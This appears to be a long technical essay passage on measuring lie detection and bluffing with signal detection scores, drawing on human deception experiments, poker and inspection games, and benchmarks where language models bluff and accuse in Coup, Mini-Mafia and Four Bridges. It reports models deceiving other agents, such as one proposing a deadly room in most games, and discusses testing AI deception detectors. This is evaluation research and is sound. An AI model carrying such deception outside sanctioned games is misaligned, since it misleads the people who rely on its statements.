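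Changing how often a claimant bluffs can also change which lies they tell. A bidder who has to bluff more may make wilder bids, which are easier to catch, so d′ will rise even though the caller is no better. Holding the bid and the caller's hand fixed avoids this. In the three-fours case, if the bidder bluffs on 25 per cent of false hands instead of 10 per cent, the share of bids that are lies rises from 29 to 51 per cent. With even stakes, a caller whose d′ is 0.75 on these bids should then lower c from about 1.2 to about zero.

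## Dividing the credit between caller and bluffer

Even when the tester holds the bid and the cards fixed, a caller's d′ depends on how well the opponent lies, so a d′ from one table measures the pair of players, not the caller alone. A caller will have a high d′ against a friend who giggles before every bluff, but the same caller may score close to zero against a stranger who keeps a straight face.

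The analyst can also score the bluffer from the same log by grouping the judgements by claimant, across all callers, instead of by caller, and computing d′ in the same way. This d′ measures the claimant's detectability, which is low, or even negative, for a skilful bluffer. The claimant's c measures how believable they are whether or not they are lying.

### The DeceIT experiments

Wright, Berry and Bird (2012), in *You can't kid a kidder*, scored people in both roles. They put 51 strangers into nine groups of five and one of six. Everyone first filled in a survey of opinions, such as whether to ban smoking in all public places. In the game, the Deceptive Interaction Task (DeceIT), players took turns as the sender, who picked up a card with a topic and an instruction to lie or tell the truth, then argued for a real or false opinion for about 20 seconds. The others, the receivers, each marked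 the statement as true or a lie. Everyone made 10 or 20 statements, half of them lies. The most credible sender and the most accurate receiver each won £50.

Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015), in *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive*, repeated the game on tablets with 75 people in groups of five, again with £50 prizes. Each person lied once and told the truth once on each of eight topics, making 16 statements. Everyone judged all the statements made by the other four people in their group, so each person made 64 judgements and received 64.

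| | 2012 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 51 | 75 |
| Accuracy | 54.1% | 51.5% |
| Mean receiver d′ (standard deviation) | 0.242 (0.418) | 0.078 (0.496) |
| Mean sender d′ (standard deviation) | 0.272 (0.509) | 0.091 (0.502) |
| Mean receiver c | −0.086 | +0.065 |
| Mean sender c | +0.097 | −0.086 |
| Correlation between receiver d′ and sender d′ | −0.348 | −0.471 |

The mean receiver d′ and mean sender d′ nearly agree in each experiment because both come from the same judgements, grouped by judge for the first and by speaker for the second. The main result is the negative correlation between the two measures. A lower sender d′ means that the sender's lies were harder to detect, so people who were better at detecting lies also tended to tell lies that were harder to detect. LieCraft, a deception game for language models, produced a similar correlation.

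The 2015 paper and an earlier overview, *Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013), both describe a negative c for receivers as a leaning towards "truth", but their formula and figures imply the opposite. Receivers in the 2015 study judged 52 per cent of statements true and had a mean c of +0.065, so a positive c means reluctance to say "lie", as it does for a caller. The researchers reverse the sign for senders, so a negative c means a more believable person.

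The senders' prize also rewarded c more than d′, since the most credible sender always looks honest. The 2015 instructions warned people that trying to look shifty while telling the truth would count against them. In Cheat, however, looking shifty while telling the truth can help, because a claimant gains when someone challenges a true claim.

### One ability, or an effect of the design?

Wright and colleagues suggest that a single "deception-general" ability lies behind both skills. In the 2012 study, neither skill was related to empathy, or to IQ among the 31 people who took an IQ test. Timing may partly explain the link between the skills. In the 2015 study, people took an average of 5.5 seconds to start a lie and 4.1 seconds to start a true statement, and the gap tended to be smaller for people whose lies were harder to detect. Someone who knows that hesitation looks suspicious could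 use that to hide their own lies and to catch other people's.

A more mundane explanation is that someone who didn't care about winning £50 might both lie and judge carelessly. Command of English could also have affected performance in both roles in the 2015 experiment, which required only fluency, whereas everyone in the 2012 experiment had English as a first language.

The correlation is also surprisingly strong given how inconsistent such scores usually are. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (Law, Jackson and colleagues, 2018) summarizes Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis of 12,704 judges and 6,060 senders. Judges' accuracy had a reliability of 0.13 and senders' detectability had a reliability of 0.67, where 1 means perfectly consistent scores. At those reliabilities, the two scores should correlate by no more than about 0.30 in either direction (the square root of 0.13 × 0.67), even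 if the underlying abilities were perfectly correlated.

DeceIT may have measured detection better than most studies, since people met face to face and each made dozens of judgements. The standard deviation of receiver d′ in the 2015 experiment was 0.50, compared with the roughly 0.31 expected if everyone had guessed. But some of that extra spread must come from who happened to be in the same group.

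Shared groups can create a correlation in another way. Nobody judges their own statements, so the worst liar in a group faces only better liars, while everyone else judges the worst liar. The worst liar therefore tends to look like a poor detector, and the best liar like a good one, even if the two skills are unrelated. Over many randomly formed groups, an opposite effect cancels this out, because a blatant liar raises the whole group's average receiver d′ and sender d′. The 2015 correlation covers fifteen groups, so group assignment is unlikely to explain much of it.

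A tournament between AI agents usually has only one group, and then nothing cancels. Suppose n agents all play one another, and their two skills are unrelated, equally variable and measured without error. The correlation between their raw scores will be about

−2(n − 1) / [(n − 1)² + 1]

That is −0.22 for ten agents and −0.47 for five. The match with the 2015 result is probably a coincidence, since measurement error would shrink such an effect towards zero even within a single group. But a tester who ran five models against one another and found a correlation of −0.47 would have no evidence that good liars make good lie detectors.

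Most evidence from other experiments is against a single ability. Wright and colleagues cite two earlier studies, neither with live interaction, that found no significant link, although one came close. A later experiment by another group, in which people also took both roles, found no sign of a shared ability either. The correlation in DeceIT appeared in two separate samples, so it probably isn't a fluke, but it could well depend on the task.

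Even how easily a sender is detected may not be a stable trait. Levine argues that people beat chance only because a few "transparent liars" usually give themselves away. *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* (2023) used more than 45,000 judgements to separate the effect of the sender from that of the individual message, and found no support for the idea that accuracy depends on the sender. Differences between judges accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in lie-or-truth answers but less than 0.01 per cent of the variation in accuracy, so the judges differed in c and hardly at all in d′. In DeceIT, a sender who told eight lies could seem transparent because of one or two feeble arguments.

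### Two callers in the wrong order

Language models may differ more than people do, so a tester has to account for the opponents each caller met. In the invented log below, callers P, Q and R each judge 400 claims, half of them lies. X is a clumsy bluffer, Y is average and Z is very good. P mostly meets Z, and Q mostly meets X. Each cell shows how many lies the caller challenged, with d′ in brackets. To keep the arithmetic simple, each caller wrongly challenges the same number of truths as it misses lies from each claimant.

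| | Claimant X | Claimant Y | Claimant Z | Raw d′ | Average of the three d′ scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caller P | 17 of 20 (2.07) | 29 of 40 (1.20) | 81 of 140 (0.40) | 0.69 | 1.22 |
| Caller Q | 110 of 140 (1.58) | 26 of 40 (0.77) | 10 of 20 (0) | 1.23 | 0.78 |
| Caller R | 49 of 60 (1.81) | 55 of 80 (0.98) | 32 of 60 (0.17) | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| All callers | 176 of 220 (1.68) | 110 of 160 (0.98) | 123 of 220 (0.30) | | |

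P did better than Q against all three claimants, yet Q's raw d′ is 0.54 higher. The usual formula gives that difference a standard error of 0.19, so a tester who ignored the opponents would report a statistically significant advantage for Q. More games on the same schedule would make the tester more confident in this wrong conclusion.

Averaging the three d′ scores gives each claimant equal weight and puts P ahead by 0.44. The standard error is now 0.26, so P's lead could still be luck. P's score against X, for example, is based on only 40 claims. If each caller had judged X, Y and Z equally often, the same total of 400 claims would have given a standard error of about 0.19.

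### A model with both players in it

A simple average stops working when some callers never meet some claimants, or when a cell holds only a handful of lies. The general solution is to add the claimants to the probit regression that reproduces d′ and c. With lies coded as +½ and truths as −½,

z(chance of a challenge) = −(c + c_caller + c_claimant) + (d + d_caller + d_claimant) × lie status

c and d are the averages for the whole test. The caller terms measure how much more reluctant and more sensitive a caller is than average, and the claimant terms measure how much more believable and more detectable a claimant is than average. A caller's adjusted d′ is d + d_caller, its expected score against an average claimant.

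This is a mixed model, a kind of multilevel model that treats both the callers and the claimants as samples from wider populations. It pulls scores based on little evidence towards the average, so a caller with three lucky challenges doesn't top the table. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, explain how to fit such models with the R package brms. In that notation, the version needed here is

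`challenge ~ lie + (1 + lie | caller) + (1 + lie | claimant)`

with a probit link. The intercept comes out as −c, so its sign has to be reversed. Their own example lets the videos differ in how suspicious they look, but not in detectability, because each video is either a lie or a truth. A claimant in a bluffing game makes both kinds of claim, so the model can estimate both terms. If several callers judge the same recorded claims, the formula also needs a term for each claim, `(1 | claim)`, since one bad bluff may fool nobody.

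Modelling both callers and bluffers shows the uncertainty more accurately. Zloteanu and Vuorre's artificial data, based on a real experiment, contain 4,240 judgements of 40 videos by 106 people. The model estimates the average d′ at about zero, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.35 to 0.38. Treating all the judgements as independent would narrow the interval to roughly 0.08 either way. Adding more judges wouldn't narrow the model's interval much if the same few videos were the main source of uncertainty. Levine, Daiku and Masip (2022) similarly argue that the number of senders and the total number of judgements matter more than the number of participants in deception experiments generally.

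The model assumes that a good caller has the same advantage against every claimant. That can't be entirely true, because nobody can detect a bluffer who gives nothing away. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, multiply the players' abilities instead. In their game, Mini-Mafia, a detective and a mafioso accuse each other, and a villager has to decide which of them to believe. Their formula is

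log-odds of a mafia win = v × (m − d)

where m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at getting the truth across (not a d′), and v is the villager's skill at detection. They estimated all three for ten language models from 14,000 games. On combinations of models left out of the fitting, the formula's error was 77 per cent lower than that of always predicting a 50 per cent chance.

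So credit can be divided among language models, but v is an odd measure of detection because it measures how strongly the villager responds to the more persuasive speaker, who may be the liar. If the mafioso is more persuasive than the detective, a higher v makes the mafia more likely to win. An analyst testing callers can fit both the additive and multiplicative versions and see which better predicts games left out of the fitting.

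### Who should play whom?

If P had met only Z, and Q only X, no model could tell a better caller from an easier opponent unless other players linked the two pairs. In *Lie to my face* (Shuster, Inzelberg and colleagues, 2021), people played in fixed pairs, taking turns to lie and to judge. The judges performed at chance, but each had faced only one liar, so the game scores alone can't show whether a particular judge was unperceptive or had a skilful partner.

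**A fixed panel** of claimants is the best choice for ranking callers, because every caller faces the same claimants equally often, with the same rules and stakes. A new caller needs to play only against the panel, and its score can be compared with last year's scores if the claimants haven't changed. With language models, that means keeping the exact version, prompt and settings. The ranking applies to that panel, though, and a developer could train a caller on the panel's habits. The panel should include several kinds of bluffer, and the tester should publish the d′ against each one, because a caller can earn most of its score against a single bluffer who is easy to read.

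**A full round robin**, in which every agent plays both roles against every other, is the right design for comparing liars as well as callers, and the only one of the three that can show whether the two skills are correlated. Ten agents need 90 pairings, counting each role separately. Adding an eleventh takes 20 more, compared with five when using a panel of five claimants. The raw scores are biased because agents don't face themselves, so the tester should use the adjusted scores. The mixed model can also estimate the correlation between agents' caller and claimant terms directly, although ten agents are too few to estimate it well.

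**Self-play**, in which copies of one agent take both roles, can't separate the caller's skill from the bluffer's. If training improves an agent's calling by 0.5 and makes its bluffs harder to detect by the same amount, its self-play d′ stays the same, and a tester who looked only at d′ would miss both changes. A high d′ in self-play may mean a perceptive caller, a clumsy bluffer or a model that recognizes its own habits.

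Equal opponents can also be used to score a lie-detection tool. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) proposes giving the tool to one of two players who are equally good at lying. Without it, each should win half the games, so a higher win rate for the player who has it is evidence that it works. Nobody needs to label individual lies, but the tester still has to check that the tool hasn't just learned some quirk of that game.

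## When the opponent adapts to the caller

The formula for the best β takes the lie rate as given, but in a bluffing game the opponent chooses that rate, and a good opponent watches the caller before choosing. A caller who folds too often will soon face more bluffs, so a threshold that was slightly too high will be much too high at the new lie rate.

### The one-bet poker game

Suppose the last card is out, and the claimant has either a strong hand that beats the caller's or a weak hand that loses to it. The claimant may bet an amount equal to the pot. Giving up with a weak hand wins nothing. A bluff wins the pot if the caller folds and loses the same amount if the caller calls. If the caller calls a share k of all bets, a bluff therefore earns, in pots,

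(1 − k) − k = 1 − 2k

Bluffing makes money if the caller calls less than half the time and loses money if the caller calls more often. At exactly half, the claimant does equally well whether or not they bluff.

A call wins twice the pot against a bluff and loses the size of the pot against a strong hand, so the caller breaks even when one third of bets are bluffs. If the claimant bluffs on one third of bets and the caller calls half the time, the game is in equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

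*Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* derives the same rates for a pot of any size. In its example, a pot-limit player who has the winning hand 25 per cent of the time should bluff with one in six of the other hands. In 100 hands, that makes 25 strong bets and 12.5 bluffs. As bets get bigger, a larger share of them should be bluffs, in line with the pot odds, and the caller should call less often. A chart from the poker magazine Card Player gives a calling rate of 67 per cent for a half-pot bet and 33 per cent for a bet of twice the pot.

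If the claimant has no tells, the caller calls bluffs and strong bets equally often, so d′ is zero. If the claimant also bluffs at the equilibrium rate, calling and folding both earn nothing on average. Every threshold then earns the same, and bias loses the caller nothing, even if they always call or never call. Equilibrium poker programs are therefore poor opponents for measuring bias. In full poker, however, a caller can still lose money by calling with a hand too weak to beat even a bluff.

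### What happens when the claimant notices

The caller's bias becomes a disadvantage once the claimant responds to it. The table shows the claimant's winnings over 100 hands, 25 of them strong.

| Caller's calling rate | Claimant's winnings when bluffing at the equilibrium rate | Claimant's best reply | Winnings with the best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 37.5 pots | Bluff with every weak hand | 62.5 pots |
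| 50% | 37.5 pots | No reply does better | 37.5 pots |
| 70% | 37.5 pots | Never bluff | 42.5 pots |

A caller can lose up to 25 pots by calling 20 points too rarely, but only up to 5 by calling 20 points too often. The difference arises because the claimant has three times as many weak hands as strong ones and can profitably bluff with every weak one if the caller folds too much. Card Player also warns that an opponent can profitably bet any two cards against someone who doesn't call often enough.

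The claimant takes a risk by exploiting the caller. A claimant who stops bluffing wins 42.5 pots while the caller keeps calling, but only 25 if the caller notices and folds to every bet. Two players who keep adjusting to each other can cycle through the same strategies, and the lie rate in their log will then depend on when the log begins and ends.

### Callers who can read tells

Suppose the claimant does have tells, and they fit the usual pair of bell curves. A pot-sized bluff still breaks even only if the caller calls half of all bluffs, so in equilibrium the hit rate on these bets is 50 per cent however good the caller is. The caller's skill instead affects the false-alarm rate and how often the claimant bluffs.

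| Caller's d′ | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | c | Share of bets that are bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1 | 6% |

The last column comes from setting β at the caller's threshold equal to the best β for that share of bluffs. All three callers catch half of the bluffs, so a tester who looked only at the hit rate would think they were the same. The best of them reads tells well enough to wait for strong evidence and still catch that many, but a tester who looked only at c might call this caller timid.

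Better detection reduces bluffing here, as most people would expect. It can also do the opposite.

### Holm's bluffing game

In *Biases in Bluffing*, Holm (2004) analyses a game in which the claimant looks at a card and says whether it is red or black. The caller then guesses whether the statement is true. The caller wins a fixed sum if the guess is correct, and the claimant wins it otherwise. In one version, a lying claimant gives the lie away with probability λ, perhaps by blushing. The caller always recognises this sign, which never accompanies a true statement.

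Let a be the lie rate. A caller who sees the blush challenges. When there is no blush, the statement is either an undetected lie, with probability a(1 − λ), or a truth, with probability 1 − a. If one were likelier than the other, the caller would always guess that one, and the claimant would take advantage. In equilibrium they must be equal:

a(1 − λ) = 1 − a, so a = 1/(2 − λ)

The claimant lies half the time when lies are undetectable, and the lie rate rises towards 100 per cent as detection improves. If the claimant didn't lie more often, the absence of a blush would be good evidence of honesty. The caller would then trust every statement made without a blush, and the claimant would never win by telling the truth.

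The caller's two rates follow from the claimant's side. Let g be the chance that the caller challenges when there is no blush. A true statement wins for the claimant with probability g, and a lie wins with probability (1 − λ)(1 − g). The claimant will mix truths and lies only if these are equal, which gives

false-alarm rate = g = (1 − λ)/(2 − λ)

hit rate = λ + (1 − λ)g = 1/(2 − λ)

The hit and false-alarm rates add up to one, so c is exactly 0. This holds for any kind of tell in this game, because a claimant who mixes truths and lies must win equally often with each, which makes the false-alarm rate equal to the miss rate. A c of 0 here is therefore not evidence about the caller's temperament.

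With λ = 0.5, two thirds of statements are lies. In 300 rounds there are 200 lies, of which 100 produce a blush. The caller challenges every blush, plus a third of the 100 other lies and a third of the 100 truths. The hit rate is 133/200 = 0.67, the false-alarm rate is 33/100 = 0.33, and the caller wins two thirds of the rounds. The formula for d′ gives 0.86.

This value of d′ describes only this one threshold, because the bell-curve model doesn't fit a signal that never produces a false alarm. If the same caller challenged only after a blush, the hit and false-alarm rates would be 0.50 and 0, and d′ would be infinite. If the caller also challenged 80 per cent of the other statements, the rates would be 0.90 and 0.80, and d′ would be 0.44. The ROC curve is a straight line, H = λ + (1 − λ)F, so the tester can calculate the signal's strength, λ = (H − F)/(1 − F), from either pair of rates.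 Both pairs give 0.5. Card games produce signals like this whenever the caller's own hand proves that a claim is false.

The claimant only has to believe in the signal for it to change his behaviour. Holm imagines a captured officer whose interrogators convince him that they have an excellent lie detector. If he then plays the equilibrium, he will usually lie about where his army plans to attack, and the interrogators need only assume the opposite of what he tells them. An officer who saw through the trick could defeat it by telling the truth.

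### When does better detection bring more lies?

The poker and card-colour games give opposite answers because the lie rate has to leave the caller undecided about a borderline claim. With bell-curve tells and a skilled caller, the borderline poker bet looks suspicious, so bluffs must be rare for the caller to hesitate. In Holm's card-colour game, the borderline claim is the one made without a blush, which looks honest, so lies must be common for the caller to doubt it.

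*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) extends the idea to detectors that also make false alarms. It calls a detector conservative if it misses lies more often than it falsely flags truths, and aggressive if it does the reverse. When the caller's stakes on lies and truths are equal, conservative detectors encourage lying and aggressive ones encourage honesty. Here are two such detectors in Holm's game.

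| | Conservative detector | Aggressive detector |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarm after a lie | 60% | 80% |
| Chance of an alarm after a truth | 20% | 40% |
| Caller challenges after an alarm | Always | 83% of the time |
| Caller challenges without an alarm | 17% of the time | Never |
| Equilibrium lie rate | 67% | 33% |
| Caller's hit rate and false-alarm rate | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.67 and 0.33 |

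Both callers have a d′ of 0.86 and a c of 0, and both win two thirds of their rounds, even though one hears twice as many lies as the other. Nobody could distinguish the two situations using only the signal detection scores.

In *Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection*, Yang, Yao and Zhou (2025) find that better detection increases lying when the detector catches few lies and reduces it when the detector catches many. Adding Holm's blush to the one-bet poker game gives a similar pattern. As λ increases from 0 to 0.5, the equilibrium share of bluffs rises from 33 to 50 per cent. Beyond 0.5, the blush alone exposes more than half of all bluffs, so bluffing loses money and players stop doing it.

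Extra lying can cancel out the benefit of a weak detector. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) models a speaker who commits in advance to a policy that the listener knows. For example, a dealer has 30 good cars and 70 bad ones, and customers will buy a car described as good if at least half of the cars described that way are good. Without inspections, the dealer can pass off 30 bad cars as good. If an inspection exposes 40 per cent of the lies, the dealer lies about 50 cars instead. The inspection catches 20, the other 30 get through, and the customers are no better off.

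People don't seem to compensate this way. In an experiment by Samad, senders lied no more often when a fact-checking device might flag their false messages than when there was no device. Samad attributes this to an aversion to lying.

### How people played Holm's game

Holm also tried his game on 42 economics students in Sweden, half of them claimants and half callers. They sat face to face for ten rounds, with about $2 at stake in each. Of the 210 statements, 137 were true, a lie rate of 35 per cent. The theory of detectable lies predicts a rate of at least 50 per cent.

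Callers guessed "true" only 46 per cent of the time and won 47.6 per cent of rounds. These results count against a reversed version of the theory, in which true statements sometimes give themselves away. That version correctly predicts more truths than lies, but it also predicts that callers will guess "true" more than half the time and win more than half the rounds. The callers' percentages imply about 38 hits on 73 lies and 75 false alarms on 137 truths, for a hit rate of 0.52 and a false-alarm rate of 0.55. That gives a d′ of about −0.07, with a margin of error of roughly 0.36 either way, so there is no sign that the callers could spot lies.

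The callers could have won 65 per cent of the rounds by believing every claim. Unlike an equilibrium opponent, these claimants had a bias that the callers could exploit, but the payoffs show that the callers didn't. Holm and Kawagoe (2010), in *Face-to-face lying*, again found too much truth-telling in Sweden and Japan. Many of their participants said they were good at detecting lies, but few would back this with money.

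In Holm's 2004 experiment, claimants also lied more often to women (43 per cent of rounds) than to men (28 per cent). Two callers in the same test may therefore face different lie rates even when the tester gives everyone the same instructions.

Callers did better in a later game, reported in *How private is private information?* (Belot and van de Ven, 2016). A seller drew a red or a black card and earned money only if the buyer chose red, while the buyer earned money by choosing the card's true colour. Buyers were about 12 percentage points more likely to follow a recommendation to choose red when the card was red. Sellers with a red card earned 24 per cent more than those with a black one, so buyers must have rejected roughly 50 per cent of false recommendations and 38 per cent of true ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.3. Sellers with a black card had nothing to gain from honesty, so the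 deck largely determined how often sellers lied. The 310 participants also got no feedback until the end, so sellers had little chance to adapt.

### Bluffing at the right rate with the wrong hands

van Honk, Will and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Testosterone Administration on Strategic Gambling in Poker Play*, compared players with a poker equilibrium. Twenty women played once after a dose of testosterone and once after a placebo, without knowing which was which. In each round, both players received a random number between 0 and 1 as their hand, then bet 10 or 30 points at the same time. If the bets matched, the higher hand won. If they didn't, the low bettor could fold and lose 10 points, or call by raising to 30.

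In equilibrium, players always bet high with a hand above two thirds, bet high at random with 25 per cent of weaker hands, and never call. Calling doesn't help because only one third of high bets are bluffs. Even a player with a hand just under two thirds would lose 10 points on average by calling, the same as by folding, and a player with a weaker hand would lose more by calling.

| | Equilibrium | Placebo | Testosterone |
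|---|---|---|---|
| High bets with strong hands | 100% | 92.9% | 94.4% |
| High bets with weaker hands (bluffs) | 25% | 25.9% | 25.3% |

The players' overall bluffing rates were almost perfect, but they bluffed more with the better of their weak hands, a pattern an opponent could exploit. Testosterone strengthened this pattern by reducing bluffs with the worst third of those hands. The players also called, although the equilibrium calling rate is zero. The odds of a call were about 1.8 times as high after testosterone as after the placebo.

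van Honk and colleagues interpret the extra calls as a costly way of seeking status. The calls may have been less costly than the equilibrium implies. If opponents bet at the placebo rates in the table, bluffs made up about 36 per cent of high bets, not 33. A call with a hand just under two thirds would then lose 8.5 points on average instead of 10, making it slightly better than folding. That applies only to the very best of the weak hands, but it shows why distance from equilibrium is a poor measure of a caller's mistakes against real opponents.

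### Inspectors who announce a threshold

Arms-control analysts have studied a similar problem since the 1960s. An inspector tests whether a state is complying with a treaty, the test can raise false alarms, and the state knows how the test works. In Avenhaus (2004), *Applications of Inspection Games*, the inspector may choose the false-alarm rate, which also determines the hit rate. The state does better to comply if

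H × (cost of getting caught) − (1 − H) × (gain from an undetected violation) > F × (cost of a false alarm)

Suppose the state loses 1 if it is caught cheating, gains 1 from an undetected violation, and loses 0.5 from a false alarm. An inspector with a d′ of 1 who allows 10 per cent false alarms catches 39 per cent of violations, so the state does better by cheating. At 19 per cent false alarms, the inspector catches 55 per cent, which is just enough to make compliance the better choice.

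Avenhaus shows that an inspector who can credibly announce a threshold should choose the one that only just deters violations. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir call this leadership in *Inspection games* (2002). If it works, there will be no violations, so every alarm will be false and challenge precision will be zero. The inspector will have done the job perfectly but won't be able to calculate a hit rate or d′.

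Without such a commitment, the state must sometimes cheat in equilibrium. If it always complied, testing could produce only false alarms, so the inspector would stop testing. When the test is accurate enough to deter violations, the equilibrium odds of a violation are

(inspector's cost of a false alarm × F) / (inspector's benefit from catching a violation × H)

If catching a violation benefits the inspector five times as much as a false alarm harms it, and the inspector has a d′ of 1, a false-alarm rate of 0.25 and a hit rate of 0.63, the state violates the treaty about 7 per cent of the time.

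Announcing a threshold doesn't help in two-player poker, where one player's loss is always the other's gain. It helps in arms control because both sides lose when the inspector raises a false alarm or catches a violation.

The problem of indifference also arises in Avenhaus's simpler example of ticket inspectors on public transport. In equilibrium, the inspectors check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, and the share who dodge the fare equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. With a fare of €3, a fine of €60 and a cost of €1.50 per check, they check 5 per cent of passengers, and 2.5 per cent of passengers travel without a ticket. Each check then brings in an average of €1.50 in fines, which is what it costs, however many passengers the inspectors check. They therefore can't tell from their profits whether they check too many or too few.

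In 1997, Munich's city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the ticket inspectors. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare-dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time to avoid them. But fines would also fall short if the checks had frightened most people into buying tickets, and the treasurer's figures weren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

### Testing the caller against opponents who adapt

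A test report should give the lie rate next to each d′ and c. If the lie rate changes during a match, the tester should score the stages of the match separately, as with different opponents. The report should also show which lies the opponent told, because the poker players in the testosterone study bluffed at almost exactly the right rate but were still predictable.

Fixed opponents should bluff at rates on both sides of the break-even point. For pot-sized bets, one could bluff in 15 per cent of bets and another in 50 per cent. A caller who can't read tells loses an average of 0.55 pots per call against the first and gains an average of 0.5 pots per call against the second. A caller who still calls equally often against both after a few hundred hands either hasn't learned how often each opponent bluffs or hasn't acted on it.

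An adaptive opponent can start by bluffing at the equilibrium rate and adjust every 50 bets or so, bluffing more if the caller has called fewer than half of the recent bluffs and less if the caller has called more than half. If the caller calls too much, bluffs may become too rare to score, so a minimum rate, such as 10 per cent of bets, is sensible. The tester should choose the adjustment rule in advance and use it for every caller. Otherwise a caller may do well only because its opponent was slow to adapt.

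The tester can also calculate how exploitable a calling rule is without playing more games. In the one-bet game with 25 strong hands in 100, a claimant who knows the caller's hit and false-alarm rates can win

25 × (1 + F) + 75 × (1 − 2H) pots

If H is above one half, the claimant stops bluffing and the second term becomes zero. The table applies this to callers A and B from the earlier log and to a third, more reluctant caller. A's and B's rates are treated as responses to pot-sized bets. All three callers have a d′ of 1.28.

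| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Most that a claimant can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 27.5 pots |
| Caller B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 37.5 pots |
| More reluctant caller | 0.30 | 0.04 | 56 pots |

A has the least exploitable threshold for this d′. B gives up 10 more pots than A and does no better than an unskilled caller who calls at random half the time. The reluctant caller makes hardly any false accusations, but gives up about 28 more pots than A and does far worse than the unskilled caller.

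The calculation assumes that neither the caller's rule nor the claimant's tells change when the bluffing rate does. If the caller is a language model, the tester can keep its rule fixed by clearing its memory between hands, but has to check in play that the tells stay the same. The estimate is also sensitive to error in the hit rate. A's hit rate of 0.50 came from only 60 lies, and if the true rate were 0.37, the bottom of the 95 per cent interval, a claimant could win another 19 pots.

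## Scores used in games of claims and accusations

Nobody appears to have published a d′ for a language model's challenges in a bluffing game. Cacioli's work on confidence in factual answers and Dong and colleagues' work on tool use come closest, but neither involves an opponent who bluffs. Designers of bluffing and hidden-role tests have made up their own scores, such as the share of challenges that succeed or the percentage of roles a model names correctly. Most of these scores depend on both how well a model spots lies and how readily it accuses. Most of the models tested date from 2024 and 2025 and have since been overtaken by newer ones, so the scoring methods will be of interest for longer than the rankings.

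### Scores that use half of the record

Imran had six models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families play 53 six-player games of Coup, some with public discussion and some without. The study measures detection by the share of challenges that expose a bluff, which it calls "challenge win rate" and which is the same as precision. Reasoning models tended to have higher rates, and Imran singles out GPT-5. Imran warns, however, that the rate does not account for how aggressively a model challenges. A model that challenged only once in 53 games, when the cards proved the claim false, would score 100 per cent.

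The challenge win rate also depends on how often the other players bluff. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to bluff the most, and no model played against itself, so the other five probably faced more bluffs than Sonnet did. That alone would raise their rates.

When several players challenge the same claim, the software picks one at random and leaves the others out of the count. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed to be the Duke with its last card, and both Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 challenged. The software picked Opus, Gemini showed the Duke, and Opus took the loss. Sonnet's identical mistake was not counted. Imran assumes that such differences become trivial over enough games, but they may not. The claims that several players challenge are probably the most obvious bluffs, so the count omits some of a model's easy wins but includes all its lone, riskier challenges.

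Imran also reports that bluffs were 7.4 per cent more likely to go unchallenged in games without discussion. An unchallenged bluff is a miss for the whole table, so the players' combined hit rate was higher when they could talk. Failed challenges also accounted for a smaller share of eliminations in games with discussion. A change of threshold alone would move the hit and false-alarm rates in the same direction, so discussion may have helped the models tell bluffs from true claims. The evidence is weak, because a share of eliminations is not a false-alarm rate, and the models may have chosen different bluffs when they had to talk about them. Imran has published the full logs, and the printed excerpts show every player's cards and decision, so someone could calculate both rates.

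*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) measured only false alarms, in which an agent doubts an honest warning. Four agents choose among four rooms, three with food and one "death room" that costs a point. One agent knows which room is which and may warn the others, mislead them or keep quiet. In 79 games the informed agent was honest, and the researchers recorded whether each of the 237 agents it warned expressed any scepticism. Those who did entered the death room twice as often as those who didn't.

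Every warning in that count was honest, so a model that believes everything it hears would get a perfect score. The same games could also provide a hit rate, if we counted how often agents doubted another agent's proposal of the death room. Claude Opus 5, for example, proposed the death room to another agent in 90 per cent of its games as the informed agent. However, the researchers' definition of scepticism includes asking for more justification, which is often sensible and isn't the same as rejecting a claim.

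### Right decisions from wrong sums

Challenge win rate counts a lost challenge as a failure even when the reasoning behind it was good. Imran's players explain each decision, and some of the GPT models calculate probabilities. Imran didn't check these calculations, but the printed examples are easy to check.

In one of them, GPT-5 has a single card left, a Contessa. An opponent claims to hold an Ambassador, and GPT-5 puts the chance that a random two-card hand includes one at about 37 per cent. Coup has 15 cards, three of each character, so for a full deck the chance is

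1 − (12/15 × 11/14) = 0.37

But GPT-5 can see at least two cards that aren't Ambassadors: the Contessa and the card it has already lost. That leaves 13 unseen cards, and the chance is

1 − (10/13 × 9/12) = 0.42

Any other face-up cards would raise it further. The mistake did no harm here because GPT-5 had already decided a challenge was too risky, and the correct figure makes one less attractive.

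GPT-5 mini made a worse mistake over Gemini's claim to have a Duke. It counted three Dukes among 11 unseen cards and calculated a 27 per cent chance that Gemini held one. It then gave its own chance of losing a challenge as 73 per cent, which is roughly its chance of winning. It had also counted the Captain in its own hand as unseen, so the correct chance of a Duke was 30 per cent. GPT-5 mini let the claim pass, and Gemini did have the Duke, so a scorer would record a correct rejection. In another game, the same model did a similar calculation correctly.

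The two Claude models rated a third Duke as unlikely because other players had already shown Dukes. But a player who proves a claim shuffles the card back into the deck and draws a new one, so those Dukes could have been anywhere. Three of the nine cards hidden from Opus were Dukes. Based on the cards alone, its challenge had a 67 per cent chance of success, although its reasoning was poor and the challenge failed. The claim was also evidence that the player had a Duke, since a player with a Duke is more likely to claim one.

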